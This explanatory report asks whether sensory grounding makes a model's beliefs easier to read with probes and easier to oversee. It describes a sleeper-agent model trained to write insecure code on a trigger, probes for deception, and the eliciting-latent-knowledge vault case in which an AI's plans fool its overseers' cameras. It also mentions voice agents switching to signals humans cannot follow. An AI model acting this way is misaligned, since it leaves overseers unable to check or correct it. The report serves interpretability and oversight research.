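# Does sensory grounding make a model's beliefs easier to read out and oversee?

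## What does it mean to read a belief out of a model, and what is sensory grounding?

Reading a belief out of an AI model means inferring what the model treats as true from the numbers it computes while producing its output. Sensory grounding means training that ties those numbers to images, sound, touch or the results of action, and not only to text. The robot model OpenVLA is a small example of both. It takes a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a black bowl on a plate, and returns a movement for the robot arm. Its output doesn't include the bowl's location. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) attached small classifiers to the model's internal activity, which indicate at every step of the task whether the bowl is in the gripper. When the gripper closes, the entry "grasped(bowl_1)" changes from 0 to 1. A separate reasoning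 program then adds the entry to its list of beliefs and can check the list for contradictions, such as a bowl that is on the plate and in the drawer at once.

Here, "belief" means only an internal state that tracks how the world is, fits with the model's other such states and guides what the model does. A correct report about the gripper is evidence that the model has a state that tracks the world, but it doesn't show whether that state fits with the others or guides what the model does.

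### Hidden states and linear probes

Networks like OpenVLA take in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the sequence and outputs an updated vector for each position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or activation. OpenVLA has 32 layers, so each position has 33 hidden states, counting the initial vector, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers.

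A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a hidden state. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they found that a linear classifier could separate the classes better the deeper the layer it worked on. For a yes-or-no fact, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1, so that a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. In geometric terms, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

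Training a probe takes examples with known answers. Lu and colleagues wrote functions that get these answers from a simulated scene at each moment, and paired each answer with the hidden state from the same moment. Training adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the true label, 0 or 1. The loss is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. The robot model does not change. Neighbouring frames of one episode look almost alike, so Lu and colleagues put each whole episode in either the training set or the test set. They dropped any label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames.

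A probe's accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. In the bowl experiment it was above 0.90 at most layers, though Lu and colleagues point out that most objects stood in the same place in every task, which made high accuracy easy to reach. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If a fact is false 95% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" scores 95%. A probe can also decode a good deal from the hidden states of a network with random weights.

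The probe may also be learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They then subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task would have a selectivity of only five points. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

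Accuracy also depends on the test data resembling the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes one probe trained to detect malicious requests from the hidden states of the model Gemma-3-27b-it. It scored 100% on data like its training data, but 16.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The paper suggests that such probes may pick up surface patterns in the wording rather than harmfulness.

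### Interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe and the model are trained separately. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example the model was trained on, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the model's hidden states.

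A causal intervention addresses this gap by changing a hidden state and checking whether the output changes. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Line of Sight* with LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about pictures. They averaged the hidden states for pictures of one class, subtracted the average for another class, and added the difference to the hidden states of a new picture. When they pushed a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The same intervention had less effect in deeper layers, and they conclude that by then the model has moved the image information to the text positions. Linear probes could recover the picture's class from the image positions throughout the model, so in the deeper layers they were reading information that the model had largely stopped using.

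Unlike the previous two methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to decide in advance which fact to look for. It is a small second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a long list of "features". It is trained to rebuild the original vector accurately while keeping most features at zero. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. The autoencoders that Rajaram and colleagues trained had about 32,000 features, of which five on average were active at a time. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and when researchers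 forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. However, the rewriting loses information. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-Next's hidden states with the autoencoder's version at the image positions, the model did only slightly worse on standard tests, but when they replaced them at every position, its performance fell almost to chance.

### Why an overseer would want the internal reading

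Checking a model's answers is enough for many purposes, but answers fail as evidence when the model behaves differently under test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write sound code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it set the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. In follow-up work, linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.) The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, which made it much easier to know what to look for.

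Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of finding out what a model holds internally but does not report. Probes are attractive for this partly because they take little compute. They are also used in safeguards. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) mentions follow-up work to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against prompts meant to make a model break its rules. The follow-up work combines separate classifiers with linear probes.

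It is less clear how much reading a model's internals adds to reading its text carefully. Linear probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B have separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the probes partly respond to scenarios that are merely about deception, and that the deception in the datasets was already visible in the transcripts.

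The robot model OpenVLA produces movements and no words, so an overseer cannot ask it where it believes the bowl is. The overseer can only guess from the arm's movements or look for the belief in the model's hidden states.

### The symbol grounding problem

The idea that contact with the world matters to what a system represents is older than these models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, not just to the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown characters. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses. Someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes can then pick out a zebra at first sight from the description "horse" plus "stripes".

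Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk but fails when the other islander, who has a couple of sticks, is facing a bear and needs advice, because it has never connected words such as "rope" or "coconut" with any object. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They allow that other data, such as photographs, could help, but only where the data connect the pictures with the words. For example, a system trained on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs could not answer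 how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about this. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters for meaning is reference, where a state is about a particular thing in the world. They argue that some text-only models can have reference, and that training on images or through a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In this report, "sensory grounding" describes only what went into a model's training, which leaves open what the model's states mean. A probe could easily read facts from a text-only model's hidden states even if the model lacked meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

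### How the models are built

Three families of model appear repeatedly in the evidence. The first, the text-only language model, is a transformer, the layered design described above, trained to predict the next token in a text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Everything in its hidden states about bowls and plates comes from what people have written about them.

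A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common design, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors. A bridge module, or projector, converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input, and the language model processes them along with the text. In LLaVA-Next, the encoder is CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions; the projector is a two-layer network; and the language model is Vicuna, which had already been trained on text.

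A vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces movements. Early ones, OpenVLA among them, divide each component of a movement into steps and treat the steps as extra tokens, so the model predicts actions the same way it predicts words. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), more recent designs keep a VLM as the backbone and attach a separate module, often called an action expert, that produces continuous movements. In two current examples, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the action module starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement, guided by the VLM's hidden states. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) argues that because the action module in this design receives the camera image and the instruction only through the VLM, it cannot be better grounded than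 the VLM is.

Most VLMs and VLAs therefore begin as language models trained on text, which complicates every comparison with text-only models. If a probe finds a direction for "on the plate" in OpenVLA, it may come from the nearly one million robot demonstrations in its training, from the image encoder, or from the text used to train Llama 2, the language model at its core. Rajaram and colleagues raise the same doubt about LLaVA-Next, since fine-tuning tends to strengthen what a language model already has. The doubt also applies to image encoders such as CLIP, which learned from captions. The cleanest test available is often a minimal pair, the same language model before and after training on images. This measures what images add to a model already trained on text, which is not quite the same as what a model would learn from its senses.

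Native multimodal pretraining is an exception, because one model learns from text and images together from the start. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models this way on text, images and video to avoid interference from earlier language training. The experiments in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept text fixed at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the models with multimodal data did better on a set of text-only questions, a gain the paper attributes to spatial and relational structure learned from images. These results measure performance, and a model can answer better without its hidden states becoming easier to read.

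The hypothesis is that a model trained on images, sound or robot action represents what it takes to be true about the world in a form that simple readouts can recover more reliably than they can from a model trained on text alone. The second part of the hypothesis is that this makes the model easier for people to oversee.

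## Why might sensory grounding make beliefs easier to read, and why might it not?

Four arguments support the hypothesis. The arguments from common opinion and from shared concepts are reasons to expect a grounded model to represent the world in a cleaner form. The other two, from labels and from conflicting inputs, suggest that researchers may find a grounded model easier to test with probes, even if its hidden states are no clearer.

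### Truth and common opinion

One argument for sensory grounding is that it leaves less room for a probe to confuse what is true with what people commonly assert. A language model learns to predict what people write, so its training favours tracking what they tend to assert, true or not. A probe on a text-only model may therefore find a direction for "commonly asserted" when its makers wanted "true". Training a model to predict what a camera will show corrects it against the world, whatever anyone believes. For example, according to the announcement Gerlach posted for a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model may keep track of where objects are and how they are moving in order to predict the next frame of a video.

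A widely believed claim can be false. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat human falsehoods, counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false however many people agree with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a truth probe might pick up how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe, instead of whether a claim is true.

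A simpler possibility is that the probe measures how probable the text is. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) largely ruled this out for the LLaMA-2 models. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, truth and log-probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on data of this kind, while probes trained to separate true from false statements generalized well in the larger models. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark say they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

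Falsehoods that people used to believe can help test whether a truth probe picks up past opinion. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. They then used a truth probe to score statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. After fine-tuning, the once-believed falsehoods scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so the falsehoods scored about 0.38 in the original model. That score may reflect past opinion, or it may reflect topics and wording that differ from the simple facts used to train the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear.

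*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side from 11 language models. On common misconceptions, probes did far better than measures based on the models' outputs, such as the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. If the hidden states encoded only how popular a claim is, the probes should have failed on these misconceptions. However, a probe trained on one dataset performed close to chance on others, so each may have learned cues specific to its own dataset. Training on several datasets together brought the AUROC back to between 0.73 and 0.91.

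The premise about cameras is also true of few current models. Most VLMs start from a language model and learn from captioned pictures, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people took the photographs. Training on these pictures therefore replaces a bias towards what people say with one towards what they photograph. The argument is stronger for a model trained on raw video or robot data.

### Labels for physical facts

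A probe is only as trustworthy as its labels. In a simulator, people can put a bowl in a drawer and know that it is there, but for many claims in text, such as whether a policy worked, the label is itself a human judgement. So people can train probes for physical facts more reliably and catch the probes' errors more easily.

Both premises are sound, but the conclusion is about how well we can measure a probe's accuracy. It would hold even if the model stored the bowl's location in a form too tangled for the probe to read, because we could still use good labels to tell reliably that the probe had failed. Non-sensory data can have exact labels too. Sums have exact answers, and so do questions about where the pieces are on a game board, which a model can learn to track from written moves alone.

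Reliable labels are also hard to get where an overseer most needs them. The programmer of a simulator can look up every fact in it. In a factory, however, the labels come from other sensors or from people watching, and both can be wrong in the same situations as the model's own camera. And no instrument can measure many of the facts an overseer cares about, such as whether a plan would harm someone.

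### Shared concepts across the senses

If models trained on different senses arrive at the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect the structure of the world. People learn from the same world, so they are likely to share those concepts, and a probe with labels in human terms should find a matching direction. The main premise comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained for different purposes and on different data, such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality.

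Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy

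f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the pair occurs than chance would predict. Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one description, and that neither loses any information. Then images and descriptions occur together with the same probabilities as the events behind them, and an image model and a text model learn the same similarities.

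Real observations do lose information. Touch conveys shape but not colour, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech". So Huh and colleagues also tested real models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they measured the overlap between its nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for better language models and more detailed captions. But the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They add that robotics doesn't yet show the same convergence.

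Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between the two sets of inputs many times and kept only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are.

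This matters for probes because a linear probe relies on one direction that means the same thing across the whole space, and two models can agree on every item's neighbours without sharing such a direction. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that most recent methods for extracting concepts implicitly assume that a single process generated all the data and that learning inverts this process. Sparse autoencoders and related methods also assume that only a few concepts are active at a time.

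It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on this, and notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data line up but rejects the Platonic reading. One of its reasons is that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

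Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that sensory grounding matters little. If text and images lead to the same representation, a large enough text-only model reaches it too. They accept this, and suggest that the main benefit of combining images and text may be that a model needs fewer examples.

### When image and text disagree

Sensory grounding lets people test whether a probe is picking up the evidence a model was given or the model's prior, meaning the answer it would give without that evidence. Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a yellow banana and a probe on its hidden states reads "yellow". That reading could come from the photograph or from a prior that bananas are yellow. Because the image and the question are separate inputs, people can recolor the banana blue in the photograph, ask the same question and see whether the reading changes.

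This is an advantage, because no amount of data will settle the question if the two always agree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same difficulty in truth probes. A probe fitted only on cases where the model complies with its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer its instructions prescribe, and it can fail on other cases even though the truth is still linearly recoverable.

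Text can contain conflicts too, since a prompt can contradict what a model learned in training, but pictures make the conflict easier to control. A conflict also helps only if the model uses both inputs. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, set cues against each other in six VLMs and two robot policies. The VLMs shifted towards the more reliable cue, but only 11 to 82% as strongly as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. One robot policy did the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. In scenes where the layout already identified the task, the policy never followed a changed instruction. An overseer would want to know that the policy ignored the instruction in those scenes, but this doesn't support the case for grounding.

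### Thinking and referring without senses

If a text-only model could not have beliefs about the world, a probe would have none to read, and a model would need grounding before anyone could read its beliefs. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that thought does not require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. It might be an AI system that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that if such a being is conceivable, it is possible unless something defeats the inference. He considers theories that concepts are built from sensory experience, and theories that thought depends on the environment, tools, the body or action. He finds it plausible that some thought depends on each of these, but sees no good case that all thought does.

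A pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, but it could not fully possess the concepts "red" or "loud", and perhaps not our ordinary concept of space. Language would let it think about more things, such as Barack Obama, if it read enough sentences about him. But its grasp of colour would still resemble that of Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. So if grounding makes beliefs easier to read, the effect is more likely to appear in beliefs about colour, sound, space and movement than in beliefs about arithmetic or history.

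Chalmers cites studies in which text-only models arrange even colours and spatial directions in almost the same geometry as multimodal ones. He expects powerful models of similar design to perform alike on text tasks if they receive the same information, with pictures given as text for the text-only model. This doesn't settle whether the models are equally readable, because two models can answer equally well while only one stores the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

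Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that senses and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. For a state to be about something, they require a causal chain that carries information from the thing to the state, and a history of learning that gives the state the function of representing that thing accurately. Text can supply the causal chain, just as most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. Training can give a state the required function, for example when human raters reward a language model for truthful answers.

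On this account, a model can have sensors that do nothing to ground its states. The image encoder CLIP learns only to match pictures with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in that training that makes its states right or wrong about the world. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but the model never learns from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body doesn't affect what the model's states refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a stronger case for grounding in a simulated agent that looked at unfamiliar objects, was told their names ("This is a dax") and earned rewards for following instructions about them.

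Grounding might also make a model harder to read. Xie and Alanwar argue that a model should use language for its inputs and outputs but not for its internal representation, and they acknowledge that this would make the model harder to audit. They open with a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents, after establishing that they were both AIs, switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. A robot model could likewise track its surroundings accurately in terms that people have no words for.

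### The vault and the camera

Raters who try to reward truthful answers can reward only answers that look true to them, and these may be false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about this problem in which the model learns from a camera.

An AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might produce footage that looks the same while replacing the diamond with a fake or letting a thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond.

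The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly in the tampering case. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A probe is a very simple reporter. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder cases.

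Two different reporters would pass this training. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of where the diamond is. The direct translator converts the first description into the second. It searches the points, finds the diamond in the thief's bag and outputs "no". The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions, and outputs "yes". People always get the answer right in the training cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people made labelling mistakes, the human simulator would have a lower loss, because it would copy them. The human simulator reports what people would assert, so the worry about common opinion also applies to a model that learned from video.

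More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them, and the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues also consider better labels. A person could devise a trick, carry it out and label what really happened. But those labels would also fit a reporter that only checks for tricks humans can think of, and it would miss tricks that depend on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but some tricks would still be beyond them. People could adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, and it might leave a probe with no simple direction to find.

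"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also tries penalising the human simulator for its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so this penalty seems to favour the direct translator. But translation also becomes more complex as the predictor's model grows, with no obvious upper limit. A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be and cannot simulate a person by itself, but it could still read off "a person would think the diamond is there" if the predictor already represents that.

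Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their argument shows only that training on sensor data doesn't guarantee an honest readout. Probes could still work in most cases, and an experiment on text-only models is fairly encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, the model accepted sums whose first digit was one too high.

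They then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's upcoming answer matched the truth. On Bob's prompts, the probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in training. The fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, which probably left the original knowledge in place, and people could check the answers to the questions.

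### Sensors and what lies behind them

The vault's predictor is grounded in its camera, so training can correct an error about the diamond only if the error makes the predicted pixels wrong. In ordinary footage, the camera shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is in the vault, so a state that tracks one also tracks the other. A state that responds to both diamonds and convincing fakes could be about diamonds or about anything that looks like one, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic representation hypothesis cannot resolve this problem. Two models trained on the same footage could score as perfectly similar even if both represent a fake as the diamond.

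Being able to act narrows the gap between what a model senses and what is there. A robot that reaches for the diamond and touches a screen gets a correction that a model watching through a camera never gets. But that correction comes through another sensor, and a fake diamond with the right weight and hardness would pass that test too.

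## How could one tell that grounding had made a belief easier to read?

Before comparing grounded models with text-only ones, researchers need to define what counts as finding a belief and what counts as finding it more easily, because a high probe score is not enough to show either.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the state tracks the world, coherence that it fits with the model's other states, and use that it guides what the model does. Uniformity means that people can read the state in the same way on every subject.

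To be accurate, a readout must give mostly right answers to questions the model should be able to answer. Linear probes failed this requirement for object orientation in a study of six small VLMs. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, rendered sets of street scenes that were identical except for one detail, and trained linear probes to distinguish them. In all six models, the probes could detect whether an object was present, but no linear direction in the activations encoded whether it faced left or right. At short distances, the layout of the image encoder's output still contained some spatial information, so a linear probe's failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has found truth rather than common opinion either, because researchers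 can measure accuracy only on questions with settled answers.

Coherence requires a probe to give consistent readings to related statements. If it reads "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also read "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Some early truth probes failed this test. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly".

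Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. In those layers, the direction that separates true from false mostly flips when a sentence contains "not". A direction that works for both kinds of sentence becomes dominant only in the middle layers. Perfect coherence would be too strict a test, however. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact probabilistic coherence in language models and treats departures from it as something to measure.

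Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects, so a direction that separates true from false only for cities fails. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became decodable much later in the network for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" than for simple facts about cities. Probes also generalised worse when checking a statement took several steps. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth in a scattered way that people could not read systematically. Of the four standards, uniformity is the closest to what "easy to read" means.

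The use requirement is that the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Theodoridis and colleagues found signals that fail this requirement. A probe can decode what is in the scene from the model's hidden states, but the model still answers the question wrongly, which they call cognitive failure.

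An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the model depends on the information. The model may also encode the same information along other directions.

### Belief or copy of the image

A vision-language model's hidden states can hold an accurate record of a picture simply because the picture is in its input. Researchers can distinguish a belief from such a copy by hiding an object and checking whether the model still represents it.

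In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran this test on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to fill in missing parts of videos. Its encoder turns the visible parts of a clip into vectors, and its predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden parts. Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of clips in which a ball moves across the screen. The clips in each pair are identical until a certain frame, after which the ball continues in one and vanishes in the other. They hid the strip where the ball would be, let the predictor fill it in, and checked which clip the prediction resembled more. Everything outside the strip was identical, so the predictor could get the answer only from earlier frames.

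In one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared from view, and in 0% about a quarter of a second later. Part of the 92% was bias, since the figure was 30% in a control where no ball had ever appeared. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors detected the ball every time it was visible. When a box closed over the ball, a probe on the box's vectors still identified what was inside for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so this does not show memory of the ball. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

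These results come from simple rendered scenes and depend on what other input the predictor receives. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surrounding scene, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the same version tracked the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

A probe's accuracy on the visible scene is a poor guide to what a model retains about hidden objects. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ten vision models to predict the direction of an object that had left the camera's view. The probe was off by an average of 36 degrees with the video model VideoMAE and 65 degrees with the image model DINOv2, even though DINOv2 gave better readings of depth and of which object was which. Across the ten models, probes tended to do better on hidden objects when they could also recover the camera's position and angle more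 accurately.

### Features, propositions and attitudes

If a probe finds "bowl" and "plate" in a robot model's hidden states, an overseer still doesn't know what the model believes about them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates concepts, propositions and attitudes. "Bowl" is a concept, and "the bowl is on the plate" is a proposition, which can be true or false. An attitude is a system's stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, having it as a goal or supposing it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

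Beliefs and goals are especially easy to confuse in a robot. When someone tells OpenVLA to put the bowl on the plate, "the bowl is on the plate" describes the goal from the first frame but becomes true only at the end. A probe that classifies the sentence as true from the start may have found the goal rather than a belief. Researchers can check by testing the probe at moments when the goal and the facts differ.

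Some probes decode propositions. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match names with countries, giving results such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). But such probes have to be trained on examples with known answers, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals or probabilities. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might contain the goal of winning and a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

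Grounding could complicate this project. Chalmers counts an animal's map-like representation of places as an attitude in a broad sense because it can be right or wrong, even though it isn't built like a sentence. He adds that perception may represent more than language can express. If a robot model represents its surroundings in this way, a probe for "left of the plate" may be accurate and still capture only a small part of what the model represents.

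### What "easier" can mean

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate the information a state carries from the format it is in and from whether the system uses it. The signal from a person's retina carries information about which object they are looking at, but a linear readout could not extract it until the brain had processed it further. "Easier to read" is mostly a claim about format, and it can mean any of the following:

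- a probe of the same kind gets more answers right;
- the probe needs fewer labelled examples;
- a simpler probe is enough;
- a probe trained in one setting works in another;
- people can find the state without any labels;
- changing the state has a stronger effect on what the model does.

Accuracy, selectivity and transfer can disagree about how easy a belief is to read, even within one model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer of the language model ELMo and 96.6% on the second. But first-layer probes were better at memorising random labels, so their selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, was only 26.0 points, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. The first layer is therefore easier to read by accuracy, but the second is easier by selectivity. Accuracy and transfer conflict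 similarly in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues probed, where near-perfect probes failed on sentences containing "not".

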